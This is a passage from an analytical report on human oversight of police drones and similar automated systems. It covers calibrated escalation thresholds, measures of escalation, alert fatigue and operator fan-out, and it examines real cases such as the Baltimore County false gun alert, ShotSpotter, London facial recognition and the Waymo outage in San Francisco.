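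In simulation, the same program reached its goal on 71.2% of routes without help, 91.1% with a 32.3% ask rate and 98.8% with a 68.7% ask rate. The simulated helper had a complete map and never made a mistake, so the program would probably do worse with a human operator.

Liu and colleagues test whole tasks instead of checking whether a list contains the right option. They run the robot at each candidate threshold, count the failures, and accept the threshold only if a system that missed the target would be unlikely to fail so rarely. For a police force that tolerates a 5% failure rate and wants 95% confidence, a single threshold would pass after 59 missions without a failure, because a system that failed 5% of the time would have just under a 5% chance of doing that. With ten candidate thresholds, correcting for multiple tests raises the requirement to 104 missions.

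The robot met its target in 11 of 12 settings and reached 78.9% in the other, where the target was 80%. But the targets ranged from 35% to 80%, far below what a police force should accept for identifying a suspect.

Other successors try to reduce the number of requests. *CoFineLLM* (2025) does this by retraining the language model, while Yuan and colleagues have the model list what the user might have meant before it rates the options. In one task, people had to intervene in about 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 16% under a method that asks when several copies of the control program disagree. Simply telling the model to reason step by step worked badly, and with some methods the robot asked for clarification nearly every time.

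### A street that no longer matches the test

Conformal prediction requires the calibration cases and the new cases to be interchangeable, as if they had been shuffled together and split at random. Conditions on a street can change enough to break this assumption within an hour, for example when it gets dark, rain starts, or a football match fills the pavement with people in red shirts. Someone who knows about the drone may also change jackets to avoid being recognised.

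Feliren and colleagues measured how well calibration carries over to new buildings. When the calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the share of routes on which the list contained the correct move at every step stayed within 0.17 percentage points of the target. When they calibrated in familiar buildings and tested in new ones, that share exceeded the target for only one of six combinations of program and dataset.

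A change in surroundings can also cause too many requests for help. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) moved objects around a toy kitchen and added new ones. A conformal threshold still caught most of the steps that needed help, but it triggered so many unnecessary requests that its overall accuracy was close to chance.

An operator's correction may also send a drone down a street it wouldn't otherwise have reached, so the guarantee based on unassisted routes no longer applies. Liu and colleagues add the expert's corrections to the robot's memory. Because this changes the robot's later behaviour, they repeat the calibration with new cases after each update. A police force would likewise need to recalibrate with new cases after every software update that affects the drone's decisions.

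The drone should also keep separate calibration results for conditions such as darkness, rain and crowds. If a scene fits none of them, it should assume that its guarantee does not hold and pass the decision to a human.

### Five measures of escalation

| Measure | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Share of needed cases escalated | escalated cases that needed a human ÷ all cases that needed a human |
| Share of escalations needed | escalated cases that needed a human ÷ all escalated cases |
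| Calibration error | sum over confidence bands of (cases in band ÷ all cases) × (gap between average confidence and share correct) |
| Error rate among kept cases | wrong decisions the machine kept ÷ all decisions it kept |
| Escalation lead time | time budget − time from the event to the request |

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 decisions need a human. The machine escalates 100 decisions, including 40 of those 50, so it escalates 80% of the cases that need a human, and 40% of its escalations are necessary. It decides the other 900 cases itself and gets eight wrong, an error rate of 0.9%. A machine that escalated every decision would include all 50 cases that need a human and make no errors of its own, because it would decide nothing itself.

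In the toy kitchen, under familiar conditions, the best version of INSIGHT caught 78% of the steps that needed help, and 80% of its requests for help were needed. The conformal threshold caught slightly more of those steps, 82%, but only 32% of its requests were needed. A supplier who reported only the share of steps caught could make the conformal threshold look like the better system.

The average calibration error can hide a serious problem. Suppose 200 of 1,000 decisions fall in the band where the drone reports 97% and is right 85% of the time, and all the other bands are perfect. The calibration error is 0.2 × 0.12, or 2.4%, which looks small. But the drone acts on all 200 decisions and loses 5.5 on each, on average. Testers should therefore report the bands just above the threshold separately.

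Lead time shows whether the request came early enough to be useful. Suppose officers will reach the wrong man 40 seconds after the drone starts following him, and the drone sends the operator a request at 28 seconds, leaving a lead time of 12 seconds. If the operator takes 10 seconds to decide and the officers take another 8 to acknowledge the correction, the correction comes 6 seconds too late. The first measure would still count this as a success, so a test should also report the share of cases needing escalation that the machine escalated in time.

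Karli and colleagues counted the steps from the start of a failed attempt to the robot's first request for help, so the count doesn't show how much time remained to prevent the failure.

### Deciding which cases needed a human

These measures depend on how people label the cases. Karli and colleagues tried two ways. In one, an annotator examined every step and marked it as needing help if the robot's action didn't advance the task. In the other, they used only the outcome, assuming that no step of a successful attempt had needed help and that at least one step of a failed attempt had.

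Outcome labels are much cheaper, but they don't show when help was needed. A program trained on them caught only 19% of the steps that the annotator had marked. Luck can also make them misleading. If a drone guesses between two men in red jackets and chooses correctly, the outcome suggests that it didn't need to ask.

A police force could give reviewers the pictures, the call and the rules as they stood at the time, without the outcome or the machine's confidence. The reviewers would mark a case as needing a human if the machine had no permission to decide, or if the evidence supported more than one reasonable answer. After learning the true answer, they would add cases in which the machine was wrong and an operator could have noticed the error. Two reviewers should label each case independently, and the report should state how often they disagreed.

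The reviewers also have to check cases that the machine kept, because these include any it should have escalated but didn't. If they check a random 90 of 900 kept cases, each miss they find represents about ten misses in the full set. When misses are rare, the sample may contain none, so reviewers should check a larger share of the night-time and crowded scenes and adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling.

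### Why people stop answering

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), Foster describes overseeing autonomous software as a problem of allocating the operator's attention, since each request takes some of it. If only one request in 20 matters, ignoring the next one will probably do no harm, while answering it interrupts other work. The operator may start to delay answering, then skim the requests, and eventually approve them out of habit.

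Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues published an experiment in which people worked on a demanding task while alarms of varying reliability sounded. Most participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true.

False alarms don't always have this effect. In a 2009 paper, Christopher Wickens and colleagues analyzed real conflict alerts in US air traffic control. Nearly half were false, but the researchers found little sign that controllers had begun to ignore the true ones. Controllers can see the traffic themselves, which may help them understand why a false alert occurred. A police operator who receives only "low confidence" has less to go on than one who also receives the reason for it, such as "two men in red jackets".

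Needless requests also affect the threshold. If they distract the operator enough to raise h from zero to 5%, the right threshold in the earlier example falls from 96% to 91%. A force therefore has to set the threshold by testing whole shifts with real operators rather than considering one request at a time, especially if requests from several machines form a queue.

The robot experiments can't replace such a test. INSIGHT's more sensitive version raised 0.71 requests per successful attempt, compared with 0.12 for the version trained on outcomes, but the researchers didn't measure how people responded to either.

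### What the machine should do while it waits

A robot arm on a table can usually stop and wait. In Ren and colleagues' system, the person halts the robot if none of the remaining options is right. But a drone uses up its battery while it waits, and the people below keep moving.

A drone that can't tell two men apart should keep both in view, for instance by zooming out. It should hold a position that the force has already judged safe, but it must be able to move to avoid another aircraft. Officers should see the identification marked as unconfirmed, and the drone must not treat their silence as approval.

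The request needs a deadline. If harm becomes unavoidable after 40 seconds and a radio correction takes 8, the answer must arrive within 32 seconds. If nobody has answered by 20 seconds, the request could go to a second person. If there is still no answer at 32 seconds, the system would fall back to sending the officers an automatic message that nobody has confirmed the man's identity. None of the robot experiments tested a drone waiting for an answer, so the force would have to try these rules in exercises.

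### Compulsory approval or confidence-based escalation

A force could require human approval for some acts, however confident the machine is. *Human-controllable AI* proposes that software decide routine, low-risk matters alone, work under human supervision at moderate risk, and only support a human decision at high risk. Compulsory approval catches mistakes that a confidence threshold would let through, if the approver notices them. It also settles who had the authority to decide.

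The threshold formula supports passing the gravest decisions to a human. If a mistake does 5,000 units of harm and asking a human does 2, the machine should act alone only when it is more than 99.96% confident that it is right. To show with 95% confidence that it is that accurate, testers would need about 7,500 correct decisions in a row, under conditions that match those on the street. A police force is unlikely to have that many realistic test cases.

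But compulsory approval takes time, and many of the requests are about decisions that were already right. Confidence-based escalation directs the operator's attention to the doubtful ones. In the simulation by Feliren and colleagues, an ask rate of 32.3% achieved nearly three-quarters of the improvement seen at 68.7%.

Compulsory approval makes most sense for acts that are rare and hard to undo, such as using force or telling armed officers that a man is the suspect. The drone can still pass on an unconfirmed sighting while the operator checks it. Camera movements and search routes are frequent and easy to correct, so a tested threshold suits them better.

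Automation bias can undo much of the protection that human approval adds. Suppose 3% of the machine's identifications are wrong. An approver who catches 90% of the mistakes reduces the error rate to 0.3%, but one who catches 20% reduces it only to 2.4%. A force can measure how many mistakes approvers catch by running exercises that mix known errors with correct proposals and counting the errors they reject.

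## What has happened when police staff had to check a machine's alert?

In October 2025 three reviewers in Baltimore County, Maryland, cancelled a false gun alert within about two minutes. Police still came and detained four teenagers at gunpoint. This case and three others, involving gunshot sensors, facial recognition and a patrol robot, come from police work rather than a simulator. Four questions apply to each case: what was uncertain about the machine's alert, what the reviewer could see, how long the check took, and whether the correction reached the officers on the street.

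### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, software that searches camera images for firearms. On the evening of 20 October, it flagged a 16-year-old who was holding a crisp packet while he waited with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice.

Accounts differ on what caused the false alert. An Omnilert spokesman quoted in Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun* blamed the lighting, the colours of the packet and the way the student held it. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, according to The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found after AI tool said student had a gun*.

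The four students filed a lawsuit in November 2026, and their complaint lists the software's confidence rating for the alert as 90%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. Yet fewer than 1% of the district's Omnilert alerts have required a call to the police. If ratings like this one are common, they are far higher than the actual chance that someone has a gun.

Omnilert's staff looked at the image first. A company spokesperson said in CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* that it closely resembled a gun and that the staff verified and forwarded it "within seconds". The school district's safety staff then made the decision that was supposed to be final. Most of the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), and the dispatch time comes from the lawsuit.

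| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | The district's head of school safety, a school safety manager and a county police officer who works with schools reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
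| 7:21 | Police sent officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

CBS News reports that the cancellation came after the search. That is almost certainly wrong, because the district and the students suing it both say the cancellation came within two minutes of the alert.

Armed police came because the principal didn't know the alert had been cancelled. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Under the district's procedure, only its central safety staff validate or cancel alerts, and principals receive them only for information. The principal opened the link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The Inspector General's investigators concluded that someone zooming in on a phone this way could miss the cancellation message. The principal told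 them she noticed the message only after trying to contact the safety staff and hearing from police that they had cleared the school grounds.

The students' lawyer says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the principal overrode the cancellation, and he questions whether she had the authority to do so. According to the Inspector General, however, she never realised there was a decision to override. No court has ruled on the matter.

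Her doubt also did not reach the first officer. She wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, UA.News' summary of reporting by the technology site Ars Technica. Six minutes later, the officer arrived to look for a person with a weapon.

The correction went to the people who had received the original alert, but the precinct heard about the supposed gun by phone, outside the Omnilert system. Nobody connected that call with the alert that a police officer had helped to cancel 11 minutes earlier. The responding officers had one more chance to catch the mistake. Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* quotes a lawyer for the students, who says that all the responding officers had photographs of the student holding the packet. The lawsuit claims that they didn't review the picture before drawing their guns.

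The alert was cancelled within two minutes. But override latency runs until the danger has passed, and officers treated the student as a possible gunman until they had searched him, more than 19 minutes after the alert. The precinct did not send anyone until about 15 minutes after the cancellation, which left time for the cancellation to reach it.

The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and that school executives and police train together twice a year. The principal had received no training on Omnilert, according to UA.News' summary of the Inspector General's report. Officials told investigators that principals had been trained in person before the system went live, but they provided no attendance logs.

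If fewer people received alerts, fewer could restart a cancelled one. But a principal may recognise a student whom the central office doesn't know, so removing principals from the list has a drawback. A simpler improvement would be to print "Cancelled" across the picture itself. The principal could hardly have missed it while zooming in, and the mark would have stayed on any screenshot. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", but a text message alone can't ensure that.

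The Inspector General also warned that the schools lose control of alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county. WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reported that officers searched the school and found no weapon.

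### One minute to judge a bang

The best-known US gunshot detection system is ShotSpotter, made by a company now called SoundThinking. After the software classifies a bang, an employee at the company's review centre, who has no images to check, listens to the recording, looks at the shape of the sound wave and checks which sensors picked it up. If the employee judges that it was gunfire, the alert goes to the police. The company aims to complete the process within 60 seconds of the shot.

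In January 2023 the Associated Press reported on a confidential company document that gave the reviewers broad discretion to overrule the software. They were to consider, among other things, whether the sound wave looked like a sideways Christmas tree. The company said in 2021 that they reversed about 10% of the software's classifications. That figure doesn't measure how often the reviewers were right.

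A reviewer can also turn a sound that the software classed as harmless into an alert. In a Chicago murder case, defence lawyers said that the software had first labelled a bang as a firework and that a reviewer had changed the label to gunfire. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2021, citing insufficient evidence. The company has denied that it alters evidence for the police.

City auditors have examined what officers found when they responded to gunshot alerts. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*, published by the city's Office of Inspector General in August 2021, covered 50,176 alerts that ShotSpotter's reviewers had classified as probable gunfire over 17 months. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. New York City's comptroller published a similar audit in June 2024. In the eight months that the auditors sampled, police confirmed between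 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings. In June 2023, for example, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 shootings, judged 47 alerts to be unfounded, and couldn't determine whether the other 771 were shootings.

SoundThinking replied to the Chicago audit that a lack of evidence doesn't prove there was no shot. This is fair, because a revolver leaves no cartridge cases on the ground, and a gunman using another kind of gun can pick up the cases or drive off before police arrive. The company cites an accuracy of 97%, from an analysis it commissioned from the consultancy Edgeworth Analytics. But that analysis relied on police customers to report errors, so it counted an alert as correct if nobody complained about it.

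Both sets of figures can be accurate because they treat the unsettled alerts in opposite ways. Suppose police respond to 1,000 alerts, confirm 130 as shootings and report 30 as mistakes. The share of real shootings is 13% if none of the 840 unsettled alerts were shootings, and 97% if all of them were. Neither percentage measures the reviewers' judgement.

An alert is also hard to correct once officers are on their way. They may find nothing and close the call, but they usually can't show that the reviewer was wrong. Chicago's Inspector General found that some officers had cited the frequency of alerts in an area among their reasons for stopping or searching someone. An unconfirmed alert could therefore contribute to a stop or search long after the call had ended.

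Officers who have just received a gunfire alert may mistake the next bang for a shot. In January 2024, Chicago police responding to a ShotSpotter alert shot at and missed a boy who was setting off fireworks, according to the city's Civilian Office of Police Accountability. The city switched the system off that September.

### Facial recognition on London's streets

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) checks facial recognition alerts while the person is still nearby. Cameras, usually mounted on a van, compare passing faces with a watchlist of about 17,000 people, according to The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. The software scores how alike two faces look on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Met has set its alert threshold at 0.64. A score of 0.64 doesn't mean there is a 64% chance that the faces belong to the same person.

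Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software in a study published in 2023. At low thresholds, black people were more likely than others to trigger false alerts. At thresholds of 0.6 and above, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups. Others dispute that analysis, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

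When the software finds a match, an operator compares the camera image with the watchlist photograph. Officers nearby also receive the alert and decide whether to approach. In central London in 2026, The Straits Times saw officers stop a man, question him briefly and let him go because the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. Even when a match is correct, the officer must therefore work out what action, if any, it justifies. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, said that most of the people flagged in the Met's latest annual figures were not wanted for arrest.

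Those figures cover September 2024 to September 2025. The cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced about 2,000 alerts. Police made 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Ten alerts were false, and eight of those ten people were black, as BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported. (The commissioner later gave a figure of 12 false alerts for "last year" in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. He may have been counting a different 12 months.)

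Officers didn't stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged. They spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. Neither the comparison on the screen nor the officer's own look at the person prevented those six stops, and officers discovered the mistakes only in conversation. The reviewers may not have caught all four of the other errors, since officers sometimes lose people in a crowd.

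The Met stresses that nobody was arrested because of a false alert, but a person can be held for some time without being arrested. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, was on his way home in 2024 when the system misidentified him. He says officers held him for at least 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints. He and Big Brother Watch challenged the Met's use of the technology in the High Court, which ruled in the Met's favour in April 2026.

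Operators corrected far more mistakes when the Met first tried the technology. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of its trials in 2018 and 2019 and published an independent report in July 2019. They counted 42 matches. Operators rejected 16 as not credible, and officers tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 had been wrongly matched and eight correctly matched.

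If all 16 rejections were correct, the operators caught 16 of the 30 known false matches, or just over half. The researchers saw a general presumption that officers should intervene, which resembles the automation bias found in experiments. Sometimes officers on the street moved to stop a person before the operators had finished their check. If the stop begins before the check ends, the check can shorten the stop but can't prevent it. The officers had reason to hurry, because someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 45 metres in 30 seconds.

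The Met called the 2019 report negative and unbalanced. It preferred to count false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in 1,000. Fussey and Murray looked only at the matches, and could verify just eight of 42 as correct. The Met's measure describes the risk to a random passer-by, while theirs describes how far an officer should trust an alert. The technology has improved greatly on both measures. In the latest annual figures, about one in 300,000 faces scanned triggered a false alert, and about one in 200 alerts was false.

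In October 2025 the Met began using 15 cameras fixed to street furniture in Croydon, south London, which officers can monitor remotely, according to Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*. Unlike an operator in a van, a remote operator can't look out at the street if the picture is unclear, and depends on the cameras and on what officers say over the radio. Biometric Update reports that the six-month trial led to 173 arrests and produced one false alert among 470,000 faces. With only one false alert, the trial hardly tested whether remote operators can spot them.

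### An emergency button that didn't reach the police

In Huntington Park, California, a police robot raised no alert when a bystander tried to report a fight. The city's police had begun using the wheeled patrol robot, from Knightscope, in a local park in 2019. It was marked "Police" and had an emergency button. That October, NBC News reported that the bystander, Cogo Guebara, had pressed the button several times when the fight broke out nearby. The robot's recorded voice told her to step out of the way, and it then continued along its route.

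The button wasn't connected to the police department. The police chief told NBC News that calls from it went to Knightscope because the robot was still in a trial period. Another person phoned 911, and officers arrived about 15 minutes later. By then a woman had a bleeding cut on her head.

Guebara recognised the emergency herself and needed a way to reach somebody who could send help. No reviewer was involved, and there was no sign that the robot had detected the fight. The robot made things worse by resuming its patrol with no notice that her call had failed. A message such as "Not connected to police, call 911" would at least have saved her from pressing the button again. Before the robot entered the park, the police could have found the fault by pressing the button once and checking whether a dispatcher answered.

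### What the alert counts leave out

Most published figures count alerts, arrests or confirmed shootings. Readers can learn little from them about how well people check the alerts, partly because one answer is nearly always right. Suppose a school district receives 1,000 gun alerts, and five show real guns. A reviewer who cancels every alert without looking will be right 99.5% of the time but miss all five guns. In London, where about one alert in 200 is false, an operator could approve every match and be right about 99.5% of the time.

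Reviewers' rarer mistake, dismissing a correct alert, is also the hardest to discover. If a London operator rejects a correct match, the wanted person walks on and nobody may ever find out. A gunshot reviewer's dismissal of a real shot is discovered only when someone calls 911 or officers find a victim.

Reviewers also can't check an alert that the system never sends. In January 2025 a student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killing a 16-year-old girl and then himself. The school had Omnilert's gun detection system, and an injured student has sued the company, alleging that the system failed to detect the gun. According to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, the complaint quotes a school district spokesman as saying that the gunman wasn't close enough for the system to get an accurate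 reading.

Information about delays is even scarcer. SoundThinking's 60-second target is for sending alerts, not for withdrawing wrong ones. The Met's figures include how long conversations on the street lasted, but not how long operators took to judge a match. Only the Kenwood case has a minute-by-minute record, which officials reconstructed after police had pointed guns at teenagers.

Cases that end badly are more likely to receive that kind of attention, so these four can't show how often overrides fail. Successes may go unnoticed. After the Kenwood review, a Baltimore County councilman said officials had shown him examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes, but the public statement describes none of them.

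The cases give evidence of how an override can fail. At Kenwood, the reviewers quickly and correctly cancelled the alert, but the override failed when a second report reached the police by phone. A test that ended at the cancellation would have counted the response as a success. None of these programmes appears to have published results from testing its reviewers with known errors.

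## How many machines can one operator supervise?

The safety staff in Baltimore County had a single alert to judge, but a police pilot with four drones in the air may face several requests within a few seconds. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one operator can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. It depends on what the operator has to do for each machine. One person can oversee several drones flying home, but can seldom watch more than one scene where officers are about to confront somebody.

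### Time alone and time with the operator

The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed the basic estimate of how many machines one operator can supervise in 2003. It compares how long a machine can work alone (neglect time, NT) with how long the operator must spend on it (interaction time, IT). *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a paper on directing groups of drones, describes this comparison as a long-established limit on the number of robots per operator.

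Suppose a drone can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. Its full cycle lasts 120 seconds, so the operator can fit in four drones at 30 seconds each:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1 = 90/30 + 1 = 4

If an incident doubles the interaction time to 60 seconds, the result is 90/60 + 1, or 2.5, so the operator can keep up with two drones but not three. If four are already flying, one round takes 240 seconds, and each drone spends 90 seconds of it waiting for the operator.

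The engineer Missy Cummings and colleagues later added waiting time (WT), because the basic formula assumes that the operator is always free when a machine needs help:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the request. With an average wait of 15 seconds, the operator in the first example can supervise three drones instead of four.

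But the wait for the operator grows with the number of drones. The table uses a standard queueing model in which drones need attention independently of one another and the operator handles requests in the order they arrive. Each drone runs alone for an average of 90 seconds before it needs the operator, and each interaction takes an average of 30 or 60 seconds. Both times are exponentially distributed.

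| Drones | Average wait (30 s interactions) | Operator busy | Average wait (60 s interactions) | Operator busy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 s | 25% | 0 s | 40% |
| 2 | 8 s | 47% | 24 s | 69% |
| 3 | 18 s | 65% | 58 s | 87% |
| 4 | 31 s | 79% | 102 s | 95% |

Four drones produce a 31-second wait, and at that wait Cummings's formula gives a limit of only 2.5 drones. Three drones produce an 18-second wait, which gives a limit of 2.9. One operator in this example can therefore realistically supervise about three drones at most, even when nothing goes wrong.

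The share of time the operator is busy matters too. In an experiment that Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published in 2007, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. By that rule, one operator could supervise three drones if each interaction took 30 seconds, but only two if each took 60.

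### Four requests at the same moment

The queueing model still assumes that each drone requests help independently of the others, but a storm, a network fault or a large incident can affect every drone at once. *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*, a NASA study, recreated this problem with unplanned airspace closures that forced operators to reroute several delivery drones.

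If four drones send requests for help at the same time and each request takes the operator 30 seconds, the second waits 30 seconds, the third 60 and the fourth 90. The operator finishes the fourth after two minutes. In the earlier example of a drone following the wrong man, the operator had 32 seconds to answer. If all four requests had that deadline, the operator would answer only the first in time.

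The average wait would hide this failure. If the operator answered 96 other requests immediately during the shift, the average across all 100 would be 1.8 seconds.

### A power cut in San Francisco

Many machines can need help at once, as Waymo's driverless taxis did on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. The taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

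Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above normal and answers slowed. Cars waiting for an answer stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

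Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help, as the regulator defines such stops. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest. The total overstates the signal problem, because Waymo says it includes stops caused by congestion, other drivers and ordinary traffic. (An account of a later hearing by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, or SFCTA, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which probably confuses stops with cars.)

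The city's emergency services also had to wait. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that 911 dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls totaled 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. The agency cautions that its records were not designed to measure the cars' effects, which are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

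The hotline was supposed to let people on the street reach someone who could move a car, but it became overloaded at the same time as remote assistance. A police force would face the same problem if officers had to telephone a drone pilot who was already handling requests from four drones. San Francisco had an earlier warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes during an emergency on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response.

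Suspending the service did not solve the problem immediately. The city received the most incident reports between 6 and 8 p.m. A backlog takes time to clear. For example, if requests arrive at one and a half times staff capacity for 55 minutes and then fall to half of capacity, staff need another 55 minutes to catch up.

Waymo's normal staffing depends on cars rarely needing help. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per person, although not all 3,000 would be on the road at once. The staff respond to requests and do not monitor the cars continuously. If a request took 30 seconds, one person could serve 43 cars only if each car asked no more than once every 21.5 minutes. If each car asked every five minutes, one person could serve ten cars.

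Nobody outside the company can check this calculation with real figures. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. According to SFCTA, Waymo also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars in operation at the March 2026 hearing.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety quoted by Fortune (2025), said that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the disruption an "operational management failure". Cummings, whose formula includes waiting time, said the outage showed the need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Stopping to wait for an answer is cautious when one car does it at one junction, but it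 blocks traffic when many cars do it on the same streets.

### Experiments with four drones and with 100 robots

Simulator and field experiments have produced very different limits because operators did different tasks. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports that pilots in one study successfully supervised four aircraft, even in complex situations. In field studies for a US military research programme, one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. *GURU* (2026), summarising 2023 results by Adams and colleagues, reports that this person's measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold.

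A swarm operator can give one instruction to a whole group, so the fan-out formula should count the group as one machine. *UAV-SwarmAgent* tested such a system with one to five drones. The operator types a sentence asking the drones to check some houses for fire, and the system returns the locations of any incidents with supporting pictures. Group instructions save much interaction time when all the drones share a task, but much less when each drone is watching an unrelated emergency.

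Several findings suggest that the number of aircraft matters less than the work they create. Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations*, studied a pilot supervising a large fleet of autonomous delivery drones over a city. The number of drones had a small effect on workload, and other mental and visual demands seemed to explain most of the changes. Aptima, a company that works with NASA on these operations, reports in *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* (2025) that communication requirements were the main cause of changes in workload and performance in one set of operations.

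That should concern police forces, because their pilots spend much of a call on the radio. A delivery drone can fly for long periods without anyone talking about it, but a police pilot following a chase may have to give officers a new description every few seconds and answer their questions.

Sudden changes in the number of drones may also matter. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, a 2026 experiment, participants watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. The researchers' model lets accuracy and reported workload depend on the size of the previous swarm as well as the current one. A police test should therefore include sudden jumps from one drone to four as well as long periods with four.

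At NASA's Langley centre, researchers flew five drones at once but had each supervisor monitor only one, according to Aerospace America. They then used simulations to study people who monitored several. *Lessons Learned* describes how researchers at NASA's Ames centre put one supervisory pilot in charge of several drones for a post-hurricane rescue mission. A NASA-funded working group was still meeting on multi-aircraft operations in March 2026, and DRONELIFE (2026) described the number of aircraft a person can manage without overload as a core challenge.

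### The staffing argument

In *Inside LVMPD's Multi-drone DFR Operations* (2026), a webinar with a Las Vegas police pilot, Skydio supports its staffing argument with a simulation of about 500,000 emergency calls in the Las Vegas area. In the simulation, drones could reach about 1% of the calls within two minutes with 15 docks, 11% with 44 docks and 64% with 168 docks.

Counting one pilot for every dock exaggerates the staffing problem, because most drones are docked at any moment. Las Vegas had 38 docked drones and usually four pilots on a shift. On a busy day, the drones made about 100 flights in 16 hours. If each flight lasted 20 minutes, an average of about two drones would be in the air. A force with one pilot per flying drone would therefore need far fewer pilots than docks, although it would need more than the average at busy times.

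The shortage of pilots is nonetheless real. Joseph Russie, the Las Vegas pilot in the webinar, said the team could easily double its flights with twice the staff, and that some civilian pilots were stressed and worn down. They must also write a report after each flight. The unit was hiring eight more people to cover nights.

Russie also said that "you can't have your eyes on four different screens" and give four different updates. His team mostly uses a second drone to relieve the first when its battery runs low. The pilot waits until the second drone's camera covers the scene before ordering the first one home, so for a few minutes the pilot has two drones at the same incident.

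The second use is to start a new call before the old drone has landed. If a more urgent call comes in, Russie sends a fresh drone to it and tells the dispatcher that the first is leaving. The first drone flies back on its own while the pilot keeps "a loose eye" on it.

Vehicle pursuits are harder. The team may send one drone after a car and two more to streets it could turn onto. Russie said that one pilot can control all three but has to look away from the target to do so, so other pilots usually take over some of them. In effect, Las Vegas is allowed to have one pilot oversee several drones but tries to avoid dividing that pilot's attention between unrelated scenes.

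In Skydio's *Two operators fly 8 drones at once*, a demonstration lasting just under four minutes, two former police officers managed eight drones while responding to reports of a suspicious person, a stolen car and a burglary. The demonstration shows that the software can handle the flights, but it does not measure what the operators noticed or missed.

Skydio's Charlton concedes that having one operator supervise several drones fails if extra drones add work faster than the software removes it. Skydio and its customers say the work is lighter because operators supervise the aircraft instead of flying them by hand. Police1 lists reviewing video and managing another aircraft among the possible uses of the time saved, but an operator can't use the same time for both.

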